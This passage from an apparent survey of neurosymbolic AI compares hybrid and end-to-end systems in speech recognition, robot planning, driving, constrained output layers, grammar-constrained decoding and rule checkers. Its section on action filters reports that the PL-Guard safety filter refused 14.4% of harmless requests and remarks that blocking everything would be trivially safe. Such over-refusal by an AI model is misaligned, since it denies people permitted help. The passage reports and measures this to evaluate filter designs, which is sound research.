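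This result required better methods as well as data and computation. An earlier version of the network, trained on the same data, had an error rate of 9.2%. Changes to its structure reduced this to 8.0%, and better training methods reduced it to 5.8%. The most effective of these trained the network to minimize the expected number of word errors. Researchers had to invent these methods, although Sutton could correctly reply that they are general learning methods and contain hardly any knowledge about speech.

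The hybrid stayed ahead for longer where there was less training data. In May 2019, the best hybrid that Lüscher and colleagues trained on LibriSpeech had error rates of 2.3% on clean audio and 5.0% on harder audio, while their best end-to-end network had 2.8% and 9.3%. When they trained simpler versions on only 100 hours of data, the hybrid's error rate on clean audio was 5.8% and the end-to-end network's was 14.7%. This somewhat exaggerates the gap, because only the hybrid used a separate language model.

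The same year, a method called SpecAugment, which hides random parts of the training audio, brought another end-to-end system to 2.5% and 5.8% without any new recordings. By 2023, end-to-end systems had the best published results on the two most widely used tests:

| Test | Best hybrid | Best end-to-end system |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean audio | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| LibriSpeech, difficult audio | 4.9% | 3.7% |
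| Switchboard telephone conversations, 300 hours of training data | 6.6% | 5.4% |

Prabhavalkar and colleagues give several reasons why a single network can do better. All its parts train toward the same goal, whereas a conventional system's parts train separately toward goals that may conflict. A dictionary can also list pronunciations that people don't use. Such a dictionary helps when there is little data, but with enough data a network can learn pronunciation better from the recordings.

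Hybrids kept some advantages over end-to-end systems. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) notes that a hybrid can transcribe speech while someone is still talking, which its end-to-end model could not do. Other end-to-end designs could, and Google put one on its Pixel 4 phone in 2019. According to Prabhavalkar and colleagues, accurate results on that phone still depended on a symbolic component, a graph that made the system more likely to choose words relevant to the situation. They also found that end-to-end systems did poorly with rare words and in languages with few recordings. A hybrid is easier to adapt to a new subject, such as medicine, because developers can simply replace its language model. In 2023, some commercial products had not switched to end-to-end systems.

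Machine translation changed in a similar way. Early systems used handwritten grammar rules and bilingual dictionaries. Later systems learned from translated texts how often one phrase corresponds to another, then searched for the best combination of phrases. The encoder-decoder design with attention was first developed for translation, and Lüscher and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it dominated the field.

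### Task and motion planning

Robotics is more contested. For long robot tasks, task and motion planning uses a symbolic planner to choose a sequence of actions and numerical routines to look for a physical movement for each.

Suppose a robot has to move a cup from the back of a shelf to a table:

1. The symbolic planner knows that the cup is on the shelf and the gripper is empty. It returns a plan with two actions: pick up the cup, then put it on the table.
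2. A numerical routine searches for a path by which the arm can reach the cup. A box stands in front of the cup, and every path hits it.
3. The system records that the box blocks the cup.
4. The planner makes a new plan, in which the robot first moves the box aside. The routine now finds a path for every action.

Whether the arm fits past the box depends on exact sizes and angles, so the planner could not have predicted the problem. The coupling is loose because each exchange passes a finished result, but a crowded shelf might require many exchanges.

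The symbolic part takes a lot of work to prepare. Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum (2026) point out in *SYMBOLIZER* that models of the physics are often available, but people must carefully write the symbolic descriptions or label data from which a system can learn them. In their system, a vision-language model reads relations between objects from images, and a general search program does the planning. This worked better than having the vision-language model plan directly.

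A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements without using a planner. It learns mainly from demonstrations, so nobody has to describe the actions in logic.

### Towers of Hanoi at Tufts University

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated robot arm. The robot had to solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of blocks from one area to another, one block at a time, without ever putting a larger block on a smaller one. The puzzle takes at least seven moves with three blocks and at least 15 with four.

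The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves, none of which showed the whole puzzle being solved. People labeled the transitions in the demonstrations, and a logic solver used the labeled transitions to infer the rules for a move. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), which introduced the method, reports the rule learned for this puzzle, which allows the robot to move an object *b* from *c* to *a* if nothing is on top of *a* or *b*, *b* is on *c*, and *a* is larger than *b*. After the move, *b* is on *a* and nothing is on *c*. A conventional planner uses this rule to find the sequence of moves. One neural network locates the blocks in the camera images, and others control the arm.

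The learned model was π0, whose weights are public. Duggan and colleagues trained it further on 300 demonstrations, half of which showed complete solutions with three blocks. One version received only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi". Another received the correct next step each time, as if from a perfect planner.

| | π0 alone | π0 with correct plans | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 87% | 60% | 99% |
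| Three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks, not in the training data | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Training time | 40 hours 26 minutes | 39 hours 42 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Training energy | 68.5 megajoules | 64.9 megajoules | 0.85 megajoules |
| Energy per attempt with three blocks | 8.0 kilojoules | 6.9 kilojoules | 0.8 kilojoules |

Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* presents the result as evidence that language models are an inefficient way to plan. But most of π0's failures with three blocks were in movement. It often missed a block, tried again and missed again. If every move has an 87% chance of success, the chance of completing seven in a row is 0.87<sup>7</sup>, or 38%, close to the 34% that π0 achieved. The same calculation gives 93% for the hybrid, which achieved 95%. The hybrid therefore did better with three blocks mostly because it grasped and placed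 them more reliably. The calculation is rough, because π0's failures were concentrated in the early moves.

The version of π0 that was given correct plans supports this reading, since it never solved the puzzle even though it had no planning to do. Duggan and colleagues suspect that the variety of commands in its training made its movements less precise, while the other version had partly memorized the three-block solution.

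The four-block puzzle is better evidence for the symbolic planner. Both versions of π0 tended to start with the movements for three blocks, even when the instructions told them otherwise. The hybrid's planner applied the same rule to one more block. But a current language model might be able to do the planning instead. When Duggan and colleagues asked GPT-5 for plans, 84% were optimal and the rest were invalid, although each plan took about a minute.

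The hybrid used about an eightieth as much energy in training. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* quotes co-author Matthias Scheutz, who credits rules that reduce trial and error during learning. In this experiment, however, both systems learned by imitating demonstrations, so much of the saving probably comes from the hybrid's smaller networks and shorter training. Those networks can do only this kind of task, whereas π0 is meant to be a general model that developers can adapt to many.

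### Learned robots after reinforcement learning

Robots can learn by trial and error as well as by imitation. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (September 2026) starts with a vision-language-action model and improves it by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Average success rose from 48.9% to 99.0% on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, and from 17.3% to 97.6% on LIBERO's long tasks. On six tasks from another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, it rose from 31.9% to 90.0%.

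These results weaken the case that learned robots need a planner for long tasks. In March 2026, *NS-VLA* (2026) had presented the long LIBERO tasks as a strength of hybrids. Its system turns an instruction into a sequence of basic actions, and a network carries out each one. After the first action, it completed 57.9%, compared with 25.0% and 40.9% for two kinds of purely learned model. The setups differ, so 57.9% and the 97.6% are not directly comparable, but the learned models' low scores clearly did not reflect a permanent limit.

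High scores on LIBERO may not carry over to other conditions. *NS-VLA* also reports results on LIBERO-Plus, which varies factors such as lighting and camera position. On each of the seven kinds of change, purely learned models averaged below 35% and the hybrid did better. Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, still describe learned models as brittle in long procedures with conditions and branches. They add an explicit graph of the steps and a memory of which ones the robot has completed, and apply this to clearing a workspace and handling surgical instruments.

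Other recent hybrids leave all the planning to a search program. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (August 2026), a vision-language model explores its surroundings and describes the starting situation in symbols. The search program then builds a plan from actions that the symbolic rules allow, so the model doesn't have to work out at each step which actions are possible.

### Modular and end-to-end driving

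Developers of self-driving cars face a similar choice. A modular system has separate components that detect other road users, predict their movements and plan a path, and engineers can write traffic rules into the planner. An end-to-end system uses one network to turn camera images into steering and braking. This avoids losing information between components, but makes it harder to find the cause of a mistake.

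Some research systems combine the two. One is UNCAP, which needs no training and lets cars warn one another about things that only some of them can see (Bhatt, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Neurosymbolic planning using natural language communication for cooperative autonomous vehicles*). Each car broadcasts its position and direction, and an explicit procedure picks out the neighbors that could affect its path. Those neighbors describe what they see in ordinary language and add a confidence value. The car gives more weight to messages that reduce its uncertainty. A general vision-language model then decides whether to merge, wait or yield, which a rule-based planner would decide in a modular car.

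UNCAP was tested in a simulator, and the tests do not show whether its design is better than an end-to-end one. The driving experiment by Marconato and colleagues came closer to comparing the two. A neural model without a logic program chose actions about as accurately as DeepProbLog, but nothing forced its choices to obey the safety rules. So far, this evidence does not show that one design has replaced the other.

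### Is scaling enough?

Belle and Marcus argue that AI needs more than larger models and more data. They list six weaknesses of purely neural systems: such systems reason poorly about structure, need a lot of data, cannot easily take in expert knowledge, are hard to explain, offer no guarantees, and fail when conditions differ from their training. As evidence of poor reasoning, they cite a 2022 study of planning and two 2025 studies, by researchers at Apple and Salesforce, in which language models had trouble carrying out procedures exactly.

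They also suggest that language models may do well on familiar problems but fail on slight variations. Logic does not depend on names, so a system that reasons logically should still solve a problem when every name in it changes. They conclude that a solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable".

Later results contradict that conclusion for planning. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro without any tools solved more tasks than the best conventional planner. The tests also included the change of names that Belle and Marcus have in mind. This change greatly lowered the scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 but made little difference to the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English also reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 mathematical olympiad.

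These successes don't show that size alone was enough, because the newer models were also trained differently. Their training included practice at long reasoning, some of which symbolic checkers may have scored. This fits Sutton's general recommendation of learning and search better than the narrower claim that developers only need bigger models. AlphaProof is compatible with both sides, since it depends on a symbolic checker and also improves with more computation.

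Other items on the list have held up better. End-to-end speech recognizers still needed more data than hybrids in 2023, and learned robot controllers did poorly on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark when conditions changed. Making a network larger also doesn't stop it from giving some probability to answers that break a rule. Belle and Marcus themselves think hybrids are probably necessary for further progress but not sufficient.

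### Symbolic structure inside a network

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) propose that neural networks develop an approximate form of symbolic structure on their own. Both sides of this debate usually assume that a network contains no symbols unless someone adds them. Paul Smolensky, one of the researchers, introduced the mathematics behind the idea in the late 1980s.

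The problem is how a vector can record the order of its elements. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding a vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum. In Smolensky's scheme, a tensor product representation, each element (a filler) comes with its position (a role). The scheme multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, then adds the results for all the pairs:

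*W*(Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f<sub>i</sub>* ⊗ *r<sub>i</sub>*) + *b*

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is a filler, *r<sub>i</sub>* is its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication. *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result without destroying its structure.

In the simplest case, the letter A is 1, C is 3, the role "first" is [1, 0], the role "second" is [0, 1], and *W* and *b* change nothing. The pair CA is then 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1], and AC is [1, 3]. Adding the letters without roles would give 4 for both pairs.

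To find out whether real networks use such a scheme, McCoy and colleagues ran a replacement test:

1. They recorded the vectors that a trained network computes for many inputs.
2. They fitted the formula to produce vectors as close to these as possible.
3. For new inputs, they substituted the formula's vectors for the network's own and let the rest of the network finish the task.

If the answers stay correct, the formula has captured the information that the network needs. This worked almost perfectly for small networks that reverse a list of letters. The best roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, and positions counted only from the right did nearly as well. Positions counted only from the left worked badly, so how well the formula fits a network depends on the choice of roles.

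They then tested GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, logic puzzles, computer code and three kinds of grammatical change. They replaced its vectors for each problem in all 25 layers. With roles designed for each task, the model's accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points.

A further test changed only part of a representation. Given −2 + 3 × −4, GPT-OSS answers −14. McCoy and colleagues subtracted the formula's vectors for the 3 in its position and added those for an 8. If the change works, the model should answer −34, as if the problem had contained an 8. Changes of this type worked 97.8% of the time. The researchers also edited the representation of a sentence about economists and polite tourists so that "polite" described the economists, and the model's output changed to match. Across 31 types of change, the average success rate was 90.3%.

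The formula also predicted combinations absent from the fitting data, such as a familiar word in a new position. This suggests the network combines words and positions systematically rather than storing a separate vector for each pair. For GPT-OSS, the evidence was clear on every task except arithmetic.

McCoy and colleagues interpret these results as support for a view that Smolensky calls limitivism, on which networks approach symbol systems without exactly becoming them. It lies between the view that neural networks make symbols unnecessary and the view that a successful network must contain an exact symbol system. A separate network learned to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that GPT-OSS computes for the final period. It was right 71% of the time with GPT-OSS's own vectors and 96% of the time with vectors from the formula. This result fits limitivism especially well, because the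 formula seems to be a cleaner version of a structure that the model represents only roughly.

The evidence has limits. The researchers had to guess the right roles in advance, which is feasible for short problems with a fixed form but much harder for ordinary text. They studied only one language model in depth, and their tests showed how it stores information but not how it computes an answer. Networks have also often failed to use familiar words in new positions. In an earlier study, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence made errors when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop orderly representations only for combinations that occur in its training data.

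If they are right, the success of learned systems shows that developers don't always have to build in symbolic structure, but not that the structure is unimportant. A network with such structure is still not a hybrid, because it has no separate part that follows stated rules. When someone changes a 3 to an 8 in an ordinary program, it always uses the 8, while GPT-OSS failed to respond correctly to about 2% of such changes.

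## What guarantees can a hybrid system give?

A guarantee covers every output, including outputs for inputs that nobody has tested. In a hybrid, what it promises about those outputs depends on where the designer puts the symbolic part. These are the main options, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Design | What it guarantees about one answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty during training for breaking a rule | Nothing | None |
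| Output layer that gives invalid answers zero probability | The answer obeys the rule | The rule is right and the layer stays in place |
| Filter on actions while the system runs | The system takes no action that the filter forbids | The filter reads the situation correctly and predicts the effects of actions correctly |
| Certificate that a separate program checks, such as a Lean proof | The answer is correct for the problem as stated | The formal statement is right and the checker is sound |

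### One rule, enforced in two ways

Suppose a classifier must give each photo exactly one of three labels: cat, dog or rabbit. For one photo, its network gives the labels separate probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1. If they are independent, the eight possible combinations have these probabilities:

| Labels | Network's probability | Obeys the rule? | With a constrained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog only | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252 | Yes | 0.59 |
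| Cat only | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.162 | Yes | 0.38 |
| Rabbit only | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.012 | Yes | 0.03 |
| Cat and dog | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378 | No | 0 |
| No label | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.108 | No | 0 |
| The other three combinations | 0.088 | No | 0 |

The most likely combination, cat and dog, breaks the rule. The valid combinations have a total probability of only 0.426, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.426, or 0.85. Suppose that training on this penalty changes the three probabilities to 0.05, 0.95 and 0.02. The most likely combination is now valid, but the invalid ones still have a total probability of 11%. More training can reduce that total but never to zero, because the function that produces the probabilities never reaches exactly 0 or 1. The model might also assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 again on the next photo. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*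 (2024) describes the penalty as ensuring that only consistent predictions are possible, but that would be true only if the loss were exactly zero on every input.

A constrained layer removes the invalid combinations and rescales the rest. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, define the new probability of an output *y* for an input *x* as:

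*p*(*y* | *x*) = *q*(*y* | *x*) × *c*(*x*, *y*) / *Z*(*x*)

Here *q* is the network's probability, *c* is 1 if the output obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and *Z* is the total probability of the valid outputs. In the example, *Z* is 0.426, so "dog only" gets 0.252 / 0.426 = 0.59.

For "exactly one label", this gives the same result as softmax, so most ordinary classifiers already have this guarantee. The more general layer is useful for rules that softmax cannot express, for instance that the chosen squares of a map must form a connected path. Ahmed and colleagues compile the rule and the network's probabilities into arithmetic circuits with matching structures, which lets them calculate *Z* without listing every combination. They tested the layer on *Warcraft* maps of 12 by 12 squares, where the task is to find the cheapest path:

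| System | Valid paths | Exactly the cheapest path |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 56.9% | 55.0% |
| Network trained with semantic loss | 61.2% | 59.4% |
| Network with the constrained layer | 100% | 78.2% |

The network labeled 97.7% of the squares correctly on its own and 96.3% with the layer, but one wrong square can break a path.

Valid answers can still be wrong. In another test, the system had to predict how people would rank four kinds of sushi. With the layer, every output was a valid ranking, but only 20.8% matched the person's actual ranking.

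Exact renormalization is too slow for larger problems. *Casper* avoids this step by choosing one value at a time, taking the most likely value that the rules still allow. To avoid dead ends, it works out beforehand which early choices would leave no valid value for a later one. This preparation can take exponential time if many of the values depend on one another.

On maps of 30 by 30 squares, the exact methods tested for comparison with *Casper* ran out of time. The network alone produced a valid path for 6.4% of maps. With *Casper*, all paths were valid, but only 12.1% were optimal. Training the network with the layer and then removing it reduced the share of valid paths to 9.4%. When the layer was added only after training, all paths were valid and 11.5% were optimal. The guarantee therefore comes entirely from run-time coupling, and training coupling added very little here.

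### Text that has to follow a grammar

Software that uses a language model's output often needs it in a fixed format such as JSON. In grammar-constrained generation, a program blocks every next token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the others before one is selected.

This takes less computation than renormalizing over complete outputs, but it can distort the result. Suppose a form accepts only "New York" or "Boston", and the model's most likely answer is "New Orleans". The model gives "New" a probability of 0.9 and "Boston" 0.1, and after "New" it gives "York" only 0.01. The grammar allows both "New" and "Boston" as first words, so the model writes "New" 90% of the time and must then continue with "York". Renormalizing over the complete answers would instead compare 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for "New York" with 0.1 for "Boston", so the output would be "Boston" 92% of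 the time.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that blocking tokens cannot make the correct answer less likely if the grammar allows that answer and the model's earlier reasoning stays the same. The example is consistent with this, because if the right answer is Boston, its probability stays at 0.1 even though the probability of the wrong answer rises from 0.009 to 0.9. The proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, which is reasonable for software but favors the grammar.

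Researchers disagree about the effect in practice. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from that of enforcing it. For six models with public weights, asking lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement accounted for only 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost nothing or improved when only asked for a format. But when one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, had to follow a grammar, its accuracy in mathematics rose by 2 points with JSON and fell by 59 with XML, another data format.

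*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion using school arithmetic problems. Asking for JSON lowered scores only slightly or even raised them, while enforcing it lowered them by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on GPT-OSS-20B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that enforcement did no harm or helped when the instructions and the format stayed the same. The effect evidently depends on the model and the grammar, so a developer has to measure it for each combination.

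Much of the danger seems to come from making a model reason inside the required format. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that small models need room to write down intermediate results, which a rigid format takes away. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of this method that applies the grammar only after the reasoning and adds fewer than 15 tokens.

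A grammar can also include what people already know about the answer. One task was to join the last letters of four names, so Nguyen and colleagues allowed only four-letter answers. Restrictions like this raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. But forcing a model to begin with "Let's think step by step" gave mixed results and lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

Output in the correct form can still have wrong content. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Commercial enforcement did not always produce the correct form either. In a test with 115 items, turning on enforcement raised the share of acceptable replies from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered the share from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. A grammar cannot ensure that a reply is complete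 if, for example, it reaches a length limit before the last brace.

### Filters on actions

A system can make dangerous errors during reinforcement learning. A safety filter, or shield, checks each action the learned controller proposes and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state.

Suppose a warehouse robot is moving toward a wall at 2 meters per second, and its brakes slow it by 1 meter per second every second. It needs 2<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 1) = 2 meters to stop. The wall is 2.8 meters away, and the controller proposes to continue at the same speed for half a second. That would leave only 1.8 meters, so the filter brakes immediately and the robot stops 0.8 meters from the wall. A filter that checked only for a collision in the next half second would have allowed the action, and the robot would then have been unable to stop in time.

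The guarantee depends on the braking strength the filter assumes. On a wet floor where the brakes work half as well, the robot needs 4 meters to stop and hits the wall, even though the filter worked as designed. The filter also has to stay on after training, because a controller that always trained with it may never have learned to brake in time on its own.

The same design can check a language model's replies. In *PL-Guard* (2026), a language model estimates the probability of each relevant fact about a request and a reply, such as whether the reply gives dangerous instructions. The logic language ProbLog then applies a written policy to those probabilities. On XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and harmless ones that look similar, the results were:

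| System | Complied with unsafe requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a filter | 22.0% | Not reported here |
| Another language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard applies its rules exactly, but it can still let an unsafe reply through because a neural network estimates the facts the rules depend on. Its refusals matter as much as its safety figure, since a filter that blocked everything would be perfectly safe. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested the alternative of leaving the policy to a language model. It gave 10 leading language models and 5 specialized guard models policies in their input and found them far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another.

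### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

Each of these guarantees is relative to a specification, the formal statement of what the system should do. If a photo shows both a cat and a dog, the rule "exactly one label" is wrong, but the constrained layer and *Casper* would both reliably enforce it, making the right answer impossible.

A specification can also be too loose or too strict. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a grammar for business process diagrams that ensures valid JSON but still allows arrows that the diagram language forbids. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that a JSON grammar can block the tags a model uses to call a tool, so the model cannot use a calculator when a task requires one.

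Similarly, in physics, engineers can build a network whose predictions always conserve energy. Chiatti and colleagues note that such guarantees depend on the assumed structure being correct. For example, this network would predict that a pendulum swings forever, but a real pendulum loses energy to friction.

Misreading the input has the same effect as a wrong rule. In the digit example, the network read a 7 as a 1, so the adder returned 3. Any checker would accept a Lean proof that 1 + 2 = 3, but the proof would not make the answer correct, because the image shows a 7.

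Mistranslation is harder to spot when the original is a long legal text. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose a check that doesn't need a known correct translation, and try it on two Texas legal codes. A language model translates a statement into logic, back into ordinary language and into logic again, and a formal tool tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. Equivalence is useful evidence that the translation is faithful, but if the first translation drops an exception, the later ones will probably lack it too, and the two versions will still match.

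### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, has sold a rule checker for language models since August 2025. The launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), demonstrates it with a mortgage approval policy. The customer uploads the policy document, and the service converts it into logical rules and variables, such as down payment and credit score. The customer can inspect these, test them on sample questions and correct them. When an AI assistant answers a question, the service translates the question and answer into logic and compares them with the rules.

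Suppose the only rule is that a conventional mortgage requires a down payment of at least 20%. The main results would be:

| The assistant's claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| With 10% down, you can't get a conventional mortgage | Valid | It follows from the rule |
| With 10% down, you can get one | Invalid | It contradicts the rule |
| With 25% down, you can get one | Satisfiable | The rule allows it, but other requirements may apply |

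AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding* defines a valid claim as one that cannot be false given the policy and the premises. If the service finds the translation ambiguous, it reports the ambiguity instead of a verdict. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* identifies the variable descriptions, which are ordinary text, as the most important factor in accurate translation. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the service checks exactly what it receives and does not protect against manipulated input.

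AWS's accuracy figure is harder to interpret. The launch post claims "up to 99% verification accuracy" without describing a test. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) makes a narrower claim of up to 99% "at detecting correct responses". A checker that called every answer valid would detect 100% of the correct ones, so customers also need to know how often AWS's checker accepts wrong answers. "Up to" also suggests a best case rather than an average. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the 99% figure.

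There seems to be no public independent test of the product. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the method that, according to *VERAFI* (2025), the product uses, though all but one of the researchers list AWS as an employer or affiliation. In ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations*, an outside commentator gave the informed opinion that the preview version could be a useful extra check where written policies apply, but not a general cure for false statements.

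### What can an outsider inspect?

Chiatti and colleagues treat assurances and interfacing as separate dimensions, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other:

| System | What it assures | What an outsider can read |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with a penalty | Nothing about a single answer | The rule, but not whether the next answer will obey it |
| Constrained output layer | The answer obeys the rule | The rule, and the probabilities before and after the correction |
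| Digit pipeline | Correct addition of the digits it receives | The two digits and the program |
| AlphaProof | A correct proof of the formal statement | The proof, but not why the network chose its steps |

One assurance spectrum puts layers that give invalid outputs zero probability in the middle, below checks on a finished network. That order is debatable because such a layer constrains every output, while a check may only show that the network breaks the rule.

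Loose coupling makes inspection easier because each part outputs a complete result, such as a digit, a formula or a program. For example, the rule engine in *Hybrid AI Patterns* stores every answer from the language model with the date, the model and the exact input, so an auditor can replay a decision without calling the model again. The engine also distinguishes four kinds of failure: a failed call, a reply in the wrong format, a judgment labeled unclear in the model's output, and a question that the rules cannot settle. It never accepts a statement on the model's confidence alone.

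Tightly coupled systems produce records that are harder to interpret. AlphaZero's developers could record all 800 search passes behind a practice move, but each record would contain mostly probabilities and a value, without reasons for the move. Chiatti and colleagues observe that people can easily add knowledge to such systems, for example by changing the rules of a game, but get few explanations from them. DeepProbLog is easier to inspect, even though its training is tightly coupled, because people can read both its program and the probability of each digit. However, a reasoning shortcut can make what they read misleading.
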